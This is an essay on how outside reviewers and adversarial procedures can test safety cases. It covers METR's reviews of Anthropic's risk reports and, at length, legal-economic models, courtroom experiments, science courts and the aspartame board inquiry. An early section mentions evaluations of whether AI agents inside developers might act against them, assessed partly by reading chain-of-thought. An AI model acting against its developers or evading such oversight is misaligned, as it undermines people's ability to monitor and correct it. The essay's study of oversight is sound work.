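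The redactions may well be justified, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could increase the danger. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. Readers can fairly safely rely on a summary when the evidence is clear. When it is ambiguous, the conclusion depends on the evaluator's judgement, which other experts can't test without seeing the evidence.

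Earlier redactions were far less important. METR had judged those in the pilot to be small and reasonable. The Opus 4.6 report had five, and they had little influence on METR's conclusions. The terms changed over the year as follows:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic had METR remove or obscure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, October 2025 | Full report, draft internal review, written and spoken answers | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
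| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, written answers | Could redact or veto | One detail about training, which METR reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions and other internal evidence | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 20, 2026 | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, November 5, 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

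METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which matters because a review with secret redactions would look complete. Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, which is reassuring, but even an unused veto can influence reviewers if they soften a sentence to avoid a dispute. METR says that publication review did not change its conclusions in the pilot, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the same about their own conclusions.

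### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

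Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. It also gave up its veto, though it can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

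METR's November assessment describes a broader power, to redact any non-public information. The November redactions show that Anthropic can keep readers from checking a conclusion even without a veto.

Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to a comment by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also hired a second kind of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture can supply far more people than METR, but a partnership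 of this size gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison angered SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, but praised METR's professionalism and candour.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. METR's criticisms in May and October suggest that its staff are willing to embarrass Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have written something different without these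 ties.

Bowman says METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, and METR does refuse cash from AI companies. But it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Some free access is hard to avoid, because an evaluator can't test a model without using it, but losing it would still hurt METR.

Gyges also traces METR's grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects this money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and was one of four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. None of this shows that METR reviewed the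 report leniently, but a court or a bank regulator would look for a reviewer without such connections.

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what the company is doing, let alone check it. A small team can still examine the few claims a conclusion rests on, as METR did with the survey, but it can't watch a whole company for problems, which is closer to what a resident bank supervisor does.

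Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Giving up the veto only partly answers this, because the company can still decide not to commission another review. The operator of a British nuclear site also pays its own challengers, but the site licence limits its freedom to get rid of them. Gyges suggests a legal agreement that would give an auditor enforceable powers, and invites METR to let an accounting firm check it for conflicts of interest. The second idea would cost little, and METR could adopt it without waiting for Anthropic.

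Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in her own name, offered a partial answer nine days later in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), though she was not replying to Gyges. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can assess the evaluators. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

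This is a good answer when readers can check the evidence themselves. If anyone can check that a survey's lowest option was "below 50%", it doesn't matter whether the reviewers who pointed it out are friends with Anthropic's staff. But the answer fails for evidence that Anthropic redacts. METR's independence therefore matters most for conclusions like those of November 5, where readers have to rely on its judgement.

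### Was anyone trying to refute the reports?

Anthropic asked METR to comment on its arguments rather than defeat them, and METR built no counter-case. It sent drafts, suggested improvements and dropped objections when Anthropic fixed the text, as a cooperative reviewer would. The process was still partly adversarial because METR demanded reasons, tried to check the company's answers against an employee's, and published the disagreements that remained.

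Cooperation also produced the best discoveries. Anthropic's own staff found the error about training and disclosed the missing survey answer. A hostile challenger with no legal power to demand documents might have received less information and found neither problem. But a challenger required to refute the May report would have had no reason to support the report's conclusion with outside evidence, and Anthropic would have had to supply a better argument or make a weaker claim.

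Cotra doubts that evaluators should concentrate on proving or disproving companies' claims, because she thinks the claims are too vague and leave out important questions. She would rather evaluators form their own hypotheses about the risk and gather evidence. METR would then be more of an investigator than an opponent, and could look into dangers that a developer's report doesn't mention.

### Other developers

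METR has already tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. These terms were better than those for METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports that spring, when Anthropic still had a veto.

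OpenAI had also completed an assurance checklist when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, which gave METR the idea for Anthropic's checklist. So other developers do let outsiders see confidential evidence, but in these projects METR made its own assessment of the models and the companies' practices. Of the four, only Anthropic appears to have repeatedly given outsiders the full text of its argument and let them publish a list of what was wrong with it.

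## What opposing advocates find that a single investigator does not

Courts gather facts in two ways, and a regulator can copy either. Under adversary procedure, opposing parties collect and present the evidence and a neutral judge decides. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge or an investigator appointed by the judge collects the evidence. For the insulin pump, an adversary regulator would hear evidence from the manufacturer and a challenger, while an inquisitorial one would send its own engineers to read the code and run the pump.

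Each procedure can lose information, as Damaska explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Inquisitorial judges have to read a file before they can question witnesses, so they form a theory of the case early and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. Adversary judges can keep an open mind for longer, but they hear only what the parties choose to present, and sometimes both parties prefer to leave something out. If a hospital challenges the pump, both it and the manufacturer may want to avoid discussing how often nurses set the dose wrongly.

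Real adversarial and inquisitorial courts differ less than their names suggest. Diamond and Zeisel, in a *Book Review* (1977) of the main courtroom experiments, point out that European lawyers also oppose each other and propose evidence, and that the larger difference is who asks most of the questions. A regulator can therefore combine the two procedures.

### Facts that somebody already knows

Competition between interested parties can lead even a naive judge to the right decision, as Milgrom and Roberts (1985) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Their judge believes whatever a party proves and never wonders what it left out. The result depends on three conditions:

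- Parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it.
- Whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, at least one party would prefer the right decision.
- That party knows a fact that would change the judge's mind, and can prove it.

Imagine the manufacturer shows a naive regulator its 400 clean tests. A patients' group has read the software and found the midnight fault. The group shows the regulator the code, and the regulator refuses approval.

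A more sophisticated regulator could manage without the patients' group, provided it knew that the manufacturer had the relevant evidence. It would assume the worst about anything the manufacturer didn't prove. A manufacturer with excellent results would then publish them to avoid suspicion, one with good results would publish so that nobody mistook them for bad ones, and eventually only those with the worst results would stay silent. But if the manufacturer might never have tested the pump at night, it may be silent about midnight because it has no results, not because it is hiding bad ones.

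The third condition is the hardest to meet in a safety review. Outsiders seldom know about a fault that the manufacturer has hidden, and neither side can reveal a fault that nobody has found. Finding these faults requires a search, which costs money.

### The cost of searching both sides

A single investigator may have too little incentive to look for evidence on both sides of a question. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) analyses a decision-maker who cannot observe an investigator's effort and can base rewards only on the resulting decision. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, it cancels out. The decision is then the same as if the investigator had found nothing, and so is the reward.

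Suppose a regulator can lower a maximum dose, raise it or leave it alone. One search might show that the limit is too high for small children, and another that it is too low for heavy adults. Each search costs $10,000 and has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. If both succeed or both fail, the regulator leaves the limit alone.

An investigator who earns a bonus for any change has a 40% chance of earning it after one search. A second search raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the two findings may cancel out. For those eight percentage points, the second search is worth the investigator's while only if the bonus is at least $125,000. The regulator would then pay $60,000 on average for $20,000 of work.

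The regulator could instead hire two advocates, paying one only if the limit falls and the other only if it rises. Each would earn the bonus 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about $41,700 covers the cost of a search. The regulator pays $20,000 on average for the same two searches. If each search had a 50% chance or better of success, no bonus of this kind would persuade the lone investigator to do the second one.

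A regulator could pay for findings instead of decisions, but *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents under such contracts. This is presumably because people who already want an outcome need less pay to work for it.

The argument applies only partly to a safety case. Where to set maxDose is a trade-off, with evidence on both sides. But favourable evidence can't offset a fatal flaw. If the pump overdoses people at midnight, it is unsafe however well it works at noon. So an investigator whose only job is to find hazards, and who earns a bonus for each confirmed one, has no reason to stop after finding something favourable.

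An investigator who is paid a bonus for finding flaws in a pump is an advocate for one side. The manufacturer already has a strong reason to collect evidence that the pump is safe, so the regulator needs to pay only for the search for flaws. This could be expensive when flaws are rare. If a $10,000 search has a 5% chance of finding one, the challenger needs a bonus of at least $200,000 to break even, and a bonus that large would tempt the challenger to exaggerate. The regulator could reduce the temptation by paying only for flaws that an independent laboratory can reproduce.

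### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

Shin (1998) argued in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that two opposed parties can do better than a neutral investigator, even if the investigator knows as much as they do on average. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, because a judge can treat silence as more suspicious when it comes from a party that probably knows the answer.

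A simplified version shows how much this can matter. Half of all pumps are safe. The manufacturer has a 90% chance of being able to prove whether its pump is safe, the challenger has a 10% chance, and a neutral investigator has a 50% chance. The manufacturer and the challenger each present their proof only if it helps their side.

| Procedure | Safe pumps rejected | Dangerous pumps approved | Wrong decisions overall |
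| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two parties, manufacturer must prove safety | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Two parties, challenger must prove danger | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| Neutral investigator who rejects when unsure | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The burden of proof matters far more here than the choice between opposing advocates and a single investigator. When the side arguing that a system is unsafe has to prove it, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch, opposing advocates do much worse than a neutral investigator. Requiring the manufacturer to prove safety avoids dangerous approvals, but so does using an investigator who rejects when unsure. The manufacturer's knowledge reduces the number of safe pumps that the regulator rejects.

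In this version, the advantage Shin finds in opposing advocates therefore depends on the proposer holding nearly all the evidence. If each party had a 50% chance of knowing, the two procedures would produce the same number of mistakes.

However, the challenger contributes nothing in the first row, because the manufacturer's silence already counts against it. That holds only because the manufacturer must offer either a proof or nothing. Real manufacturers offer something in between, such as 400 tests without a failure, and may withhold a result that would undermine that evidence.

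### Cross-examining a party that may be hiding something

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model this kind of selective disclosure. The plaintiff, who bears the burden of proof, corresponds to the manufacturer, and the defendant to the challenger. Each side decides how hard to search for evidence. In their numerical example, each side is equally likely to be right. There is always one piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and half the time there is also a second piece that settles the question. A plaintiff who finds a favourable first piece and an unfavourable second one shows the court only the first.

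If the defendant hasn't found the second piece, all it can do is cross-examine the plaintiff. Its questions may suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something, but they can also make an honest plaintiff look dishonest. In the example, cross-examination discredits 85% of plaintiffs who withheld evidence and 44% of those who withheld nothing. The first two rows below come from Fluet and Lanzi's example, and the error rates follow from their assumptions:

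| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% |
| Plaintiff wins when in the wrong | 19% | 8% |
| Plaintiff loses when in the right | 27% | 45% |
| Wrong decisions overall | 23% | 26% |

Cross-examination makes the court less accurate because both sides search less for evidence. The defendant relies on questioning the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding its own, and the plaintiff has less to gain from finding evidence that the defendant may discredit.

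For a safety regulator, though, approving a dangerous pump is worse than rejecting a safe one. Cross-examination more than halves the rate at which plaintiffs win when they should lose, which corresponds to dangerous approvals. On these figures, it is worthwhile if a dangerous approval is more than about one and a half times as bad as a needless rejection, as it surely is for a device that can kill its wearer. The figures show only the direction of the effect, because Fluet and Lanzi's court treats both errors as equally serious, whereas a cautious regulator would demand stronger evidence from the start.

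Fluet and Lanzi also recommend letting the party that was cross-examined answer through its own lawyer. This restores credibility to honest testimony more often than to dishonest testimony, so the court makes fewer mistakes with whatever evidence the plaintiff has found. Manufacturers should likewise have a chance to reply after a challenger questions them.

All these models assume that nobody forges evidence. Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* instead lets parties distort evidence at a cost. In their model, each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone, so a challenger may make the manufacturer somewhat more truthful.

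### Student lawyers and the evidence they buy

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), the psychologists Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested some of these ideas by having 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked down another, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

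The students bought facts from the experimenters with points they wanted to keep, and each extra fact took more points than the last. Half acted as advocates, whose reward depended partly on winning. The others were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The experimenters set the share of each student's facts that favoured that student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

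Advocates searched harder only when they were losing. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. With 50% or 75% there was no significant difference. Advocates also passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, so the mixture of facts that reached the judge depended on who the lawyers were:

| Facts found that favoured a party | Shown by two neutral lawyers | Shown by the party's advocate and a neutral lawyer | Shown by two opposing advocates |
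| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | About 25% | About 33% | About 36% |
| 50% | About 50% | About 60% | About 50% |
| 75% | About 75% | About 88% | About 64% |

Two advocates made the weaker side look stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues see some value in this, because early evidence may be unrepresentative and extra searching by the side it disfavors helps to correct it. But if the early evidence was representative, the extra searching misleads the judge.

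The middle arrangement most resembles an ordinary safety review, in which a manufacturer argues for its product and a neutral assessor looks at the result. It favoured the party with the advocate every time. A neutral assessor who reports both strengths and weaknesses does not offset a manufacturer who reports only strengths.

Adding an opponent corrected that bias when the facts were evenly divided, but it did not bring out more facts. The judge received about 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable difference between arrangements. This is evidence against the claim that opposing lawyers generally uncover more facts.

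A safety panel, however, needs the right fact more than it needs many facts. A challenger searches hardest when most of the evidence favours the pump, which is useful because a remaining flaw is hardest to see in those cases. The same incentive leads the manufacturer of a bad pump to search harder for something reassuring. This will mislead a regulator who counts the facts on each side, but it should not mislead one who asks whether any single fact is fatal to the safety case.

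Diamond and Zeisel doubt that busy lawyers would behave like these students, who had only one case each. A lawyer with many cases might give up on a weak one and work on another. A challenger responsible for 30 safety cases could similarly focus on the cases that are easiest to attack and accept the most convincing ones with little scrutiny.

The students also had equal access to the evidence, since they could all buy facts from the same pool at the same prices. The pump's manufacturer may refuse to give a challenger its evidence.

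### The judge's prior opinion

In an experiment published in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind studied the judge instead of the lawyers. Student judges heard 50 short facts about a similar fight, 25 suggesting that the violence was lawful and 25 that it was not. Some heard all 50 from one person, and others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defender. Beforehand, the experimenters had made half of the judges expect guilt by reading them cases in which such violence was mostly unlawful.

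The number of presenters made no significant difference among judges without the induced bias, but biased judges convicted significantly more often when one person presented everything. According to Damaska, the gap was widest halfway through, among judges who had heard only the evidence of guilt.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what they hear from someone they expect to be partisan and are less critical of someone who seems balanced. If so, a regulator who has approved 20 similar pumps and expects to approve the next should hear the evidence against it from an opponent rather than from a neutral summary.

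Damaska objects that the experiment did not test which procedure finds the truth. The judges received every fact ready-made and had no reason to doubt any. Nobody searched for evidence or questioned a witness, and the inquisitorial judges were as passive as the others. The case also had no right answer, so the judges who followed their bias may have been correct.

He proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list everything visible in the film, and show it to witnesses. Judges would then learn about the crime from the witnesses under one procedure or the other, and the researchers would check the judges' findings against the list.

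Later research indicates that arguing for a side can bias the advocates themselves. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument, and within 40 minutes their predictions substantially favoured that side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, suggests that arguing for a side distorts how people interpret evidence as well as what they believe.

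This supports Nemeth's view that people who build a thorough opposing case may come to believe it. It also means that a challenger's confidence is weak evidence of whether the pump is dangerous, and that neither side should make the decision.

### When one side has the evidence and the money

The experiment most relevant to a safety case varied who knew the hidden facts. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) measured how often decisive facts came out and how often the decision was correct. Inquisitorial procedure did better on both measures when the information was private, but adversarial procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, so that what one side knew bore on what the other was hiding.

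The likely reason is that a challenger needs a clue. If only one engineer at the company knows about the midnight fault, the challenger could ask questions for days without mentioning midnight. An inspector who can demand every test log has a better chance of finding it. But if a nurse has noticed odd readings in the early morning, the challenger knows to ask about those hours.

When a proposer holds nearly all the evidence, the situation is close to the private case, where the experiment's results favour an investigator who can demand documents. Outsiders can still have useful clues from experience with similar systems, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic about the training of Claude Opus 4.

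*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that sees each party's most favourable evidence with an investigator who averages a neutral sample, and finds that neither is always better.

The extremes become misleading when one side can make more attempts than the other. Suppose measurements of the pump's battery life follow a bell curve around the true average. The manufacturer takes 100 measurements and reports the best, while the challenger takes ten and reports the worst. On average, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the true average, and the worst of ten is about 1.5 below it. A regulator who splits the difference will overestimate battery life by about half a standard deviation, even though both reports are true.

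One confirmed dose above maxDose refutes the claim "no single dose will exceed maxDose", however many good results the manufacturer has, so the regulator should not compromise between the two sides on claims like this. An adversarial process suits such claims well because the challenger is looking for the worst case, but ten attempts are much less likely to find it than 100.

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate. Inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls all the spending, may therefore be better. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both by keeping the opposing parties and funding the poorer one.

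### Which disclosure duties would help

A duty to hand over everything relevant is hard to enforce if nobody else knows what exists. The manufacturer should therefore register each test before running it, with the software version and the planned doses. If it later omits a registered test, the regulator can safely assume the result was bad, and the sceptical reasoning described earlier works again.

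Registration doesn't help if the manufacturer avoids the tests that worry it. A strict duty to disclose may encourage this, because a company can't be forced to reveal a result it never obtained. The regulator should also require a minimum set of tests, including large doses and overnight use, and let the challenger add others.

The challenger needs the raw logs, the code and a working pump early enough to use them. This makes the review less like Block and colleagues' private case, since both sides can then see much of the same evidence. A single day with hundreds of pages, which is what Camarda had for Orion's heat shield, would not be enough. The manufacturer could pay for the challenger's work through a fund that the regulator controls, so that the company would not choose the challenger or set the amount.

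Inspectors would still have to check that the manufacturer's records are complete. If they examine a random 10% of test sessions, they have a 10% chance of finding any particular unregistered test. The penalty for hiding a test must then be roughly ten times what the manufacturer gains by hiding it, or the manufacturer will profit on average.

Some evidence is too sensitive to give to a challenger because it would expose trade secrets or patients' medical records. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for US campus hearings on sexual assault in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the ones most likely to clarify the case. A challenger to the pump could similarly give questions to the regulator's inspectors, who would put them to the engineers and check the answers against the confidential files. The challenger would have to trust the inspectors to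 ask difficult follow-up questions.

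## Science courts and public hearings on technical disputes

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to judge disputed scientific facts when governments have to make decisions about technology before scientists agree. According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, governments usually turned to advisory committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public.

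He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, keep the judges apart from the advocates, and publish the results. The article attracted little attention. In 1975 he proposed the idea again, adding cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished judges. Journalists called it a "science court", a name he never liked.

### The procedure of 1976

The Ford administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz in the chair, which published a detailed procedure in August 1976:

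1. The organisers invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, and choose a case manager for each, much as a government agency chooses a contractor.
2. They appoint a referee and a panel of judges. The judges are established scientists from fields next to the disputed one, so that they can follow the argument without having taken a side in it.
3. Each case manager submits a list of factual statements, with evidence. Statements about what anyone *ought* to do are not allowed.
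4. Each side accepts or challenges the other's statements, and the referee tries to settle disagreements by mediation.
5. The case managers argue about the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish the statements both sides accept, their own findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions that nobody can answer yet. They may suggest research but not policy.

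For the insulin pump, the court could consider how many small children would suffer dangerously low blood sugar at maxDose, but not how many such cases are acceptable in exchange for better treatment of everyone else.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, came to support a trial during the meeting, as the sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993). By January 1977, 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter then replaced Gerald Ford as president. Carter had also endorsed the principle, but his administration had other priorities, and the full federal trial never took place.

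### A power line across Minnesota

The best-known attempt to hold a science court was in Minnesota. Two electricity companies wanted to build a 172-mile high-voltage line across the west of the state, and the route ran diagonally through many farmers' fields. In March 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, offered to hold a science court on whether the line would endanger health. His staff thought the courts and the legislature should deal with the farmers' other complaints, about compensation and how the companies had chosen the route.

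The companies accepted this scope. According to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, the farmers wanted the court to also consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, and whether the companies should be able to take land by compulsory purchase. They wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich refused both requests in spring 1978, and the court never sat.

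Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers who had joined the protest. They concluded that health had never been the main issue. The farmers objected to sacrificing their land for a public need they doubted existed, but procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them an opening to talk about health. Casper was not neutral, since he ran for lieutenant governor on the issue, but the farmers' demands support his account.

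The state held ordinary public hearings, rejected the claims of harm to health and allowed construction, and its Supreme Court upheld the decision, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). Opponents still blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunfire injured a guard. A finding by scientist-judges might have carried more weight with the farmers, but it would not have addressed why they should give up their land.

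Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded that a science court could help with a limited regulatory question on which scientists disagree, but not once the dispute has become public. Most safety cases have not yet become the subject of public dispute when a regulator reviews them.

### Critics of fusion reactors

While Minnesota was arguing about scope, US energy officials used a similar procedure without much publicity. In spring 1977 they had to compare eleven unconventional fusion reactor designs, and thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Each design had Advocates, usually people who had helped to develop it, and Critics, whose job was to find the crucial weaknesses in its physics and technology. A panel of physicists and engineers, with one member from the electricity industry, then scored each design on whether the physics was sound, whether engineers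 could develop the technology, and whether anyone would want the resulting reactor.

This is closer to a safety review than the Minnesota dispute was, because the question was technical and the participants could understand each other's evidence. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased. He said the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that some Critics came to support a design after its Advocates produced convincing evidence. People who are only playing a part seldom do that, so these Critics seem to have avoided the problem that Nemeth found with devil's advocates. But Decker also complained that some Critics did not understand the role or take it seriously. There was no ordinary peer review of the same designs for comparison, so it is unknown whether the Critics found more flaws than peer reviewers would have.

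Kantrowitz thought the procedure had gone ahead because the officials had the power to insist on it, a power the governor of Minnesota had lacked. A regulator that can refuse a licence has the same power over a manufacturer.

### Turning doubts into testable claims

Mazur tried the first half of the procedure himself. Between 1974 and 1977, experts in New York State had testified against one another about whether the fields around high-voltage lines were harmful, but the two sides had almost never communicated directly. Mazur wrote to both sides, offered to act as referee, and described the result in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981), first published as an article in 1979. His co-authors, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, were the two experts who opposed the lines. They joined him as authors only after the exchange was over.

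Marino and Becker first sent him three claims. They said that such fields *can* cause biological effects in people, that the fields around power lines are *likely* to do so, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. Most of the four opposing experts who received the list called it vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, for example, they would have had to rule out every conceivable biological effect.

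In the revised list, Marino and Becker claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge, and suggested specifying the field strength and listing all the measurements.

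The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one of their opponents believed weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he did not hold this view.

Mazur regards the revised list as a clear improvement. It is one for a scientific debate, but it also shifted the burden of proof to the critics. They first objected that nobody had shown the lines to be safe, which is a legitimate objection to a safety case. By the end they were predicting specific harms, which they could not support if nobody had studied people living near such lines. A referee in a safety review should therefore ask challengers to specify which step of the argument is unsupported, without requiring them to predict an injury.

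Mazur then proposed a debate, but the experts who thought the lines were safe refused. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Another worried that the court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences.

Mazur later saw the same pattern wherever anyone tried the procedure. Only the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing. Refusing one is rational when the winning side has little to gain, so voluntary hearings will be rarest where the proposer is already confident of approval.

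### Are the judges necessary?

Kantrowitz ran several small hearings at universities, on subjects such as the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and the feasibility of the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Looking back on these and his own exchange, Mazur noticed that opposing experts disagreed about far fewer facts than they had expected. Nobody could settle the disagreements that remained, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that the court did not need judges. A referee could help both sides list what they agreed and disagreed about, and give both lists to policymakers.

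Those lists would be useful in any safety review. But removing the judges makes less sense when the proposer has to prove that something is safe, because an unanswered question then counts against approval. Somebody has to decide whether the data are inconclusive and whether the gap is large enough to matter. A board of scientists had to make both judgments about an artificial sweetener in 1980.

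### The aspartame board

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved the sweetener aspartame in July 1974, for use in dry foods. The approval drew objections from John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for a Public Board of Inquiry made up of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never used this procedure before.

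The FDA took more than five years to convene the board, mainly because its investigators had found problems in the research of the manufacturer, G.D. Searle. The agency suspended its approval, and auditors spent over two years checking 15 studies before concluding that they were authentic.

FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) describes how the board worked. Olney, Searle and the agency's Bureau of Foods all nominated members, and the acting commissioner chose a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. While the parties were settling the agenda, Olney added the concern that aspartame might cause brain tumours. The Bureau of Foods disagreed with him, but the commissioner at the time let the board consider it.

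The FDA asked the board about the facts and about whether aspartame should be on the market, whereas Kantrowitz's court would have ruled only on the facts.

After three days of hearings, the board issued its decision on October 1, 1980. It rejected Olney's original objection, that aspartame could cause brain damage, but accepted the one he had added about brain tumours. The board found that Searle's rat studies did not rule out such tumours, and it withdrew approval pending more animal tests.

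Much of the argument was about how often rats of this strain develop brain tumours *without* eating aspartame:

| Rats that had not eaten aspartame | Share with brain tumours |
| --- | --- |
| Three published studies that the board relied on | 0.09%, 0.6% and 0.7% |
| Searle's own control groups | About 2% (7 of 356) |
| National Cancer Institute's control groups | 2.2% (8 of 368) |
| Another study cited at the hearing | 3.2% |

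If the true rate was 0.7%, seven or more tumours among 356 healthy rats would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The board therefore had reason to think something was wrong with Searle's control groups. If so, comparing them with the treated rats would prove little. This objection, an undermining defeater, weakened Searle's evidence of safety but did not show that aspartame causes tumours.

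### The commissioner's reversal

In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the board's finding on brain damage, overturned its finding on tumours and approved aspartame. He gave more weight to the higher background tumour rates, arguing that pathologists are more likely to miss a tumour than to record one that isn't there. The National Cancer Institute's rats also came from the same strain and supplier as Searle's, and the same laboratory had taken part in both sets of studies.

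This is a good answer to the board's main doubt. Hayes also wrote that the apparent link between dose and tumours in one of the two key studies depended largely on a single unusual tumour that appeared very early. He added that the board had made factual errors about when tumours started.

Hayes's use of a new Japanese rat study is harder to defend. The study apparently found no link with brain tumours, but it entered the record after the board had issued its decision, and Hayes acknowledged that the hearing's participants had not critiqued it. He treated it only as additional support, but a hearing loses its purpose if evidence that helps one side can arrive after cross-examination is over.

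According to UPI (1987), three statisticians on Commissioner Hayes's own advisory team disagreed with him and thought that Searle had not proved aspartame safe with "reasonable certainty", the legal standard. Hayes had been in office for less than three months. In *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that the FDA had followed its process. They found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes, but they did not try to judge the science.

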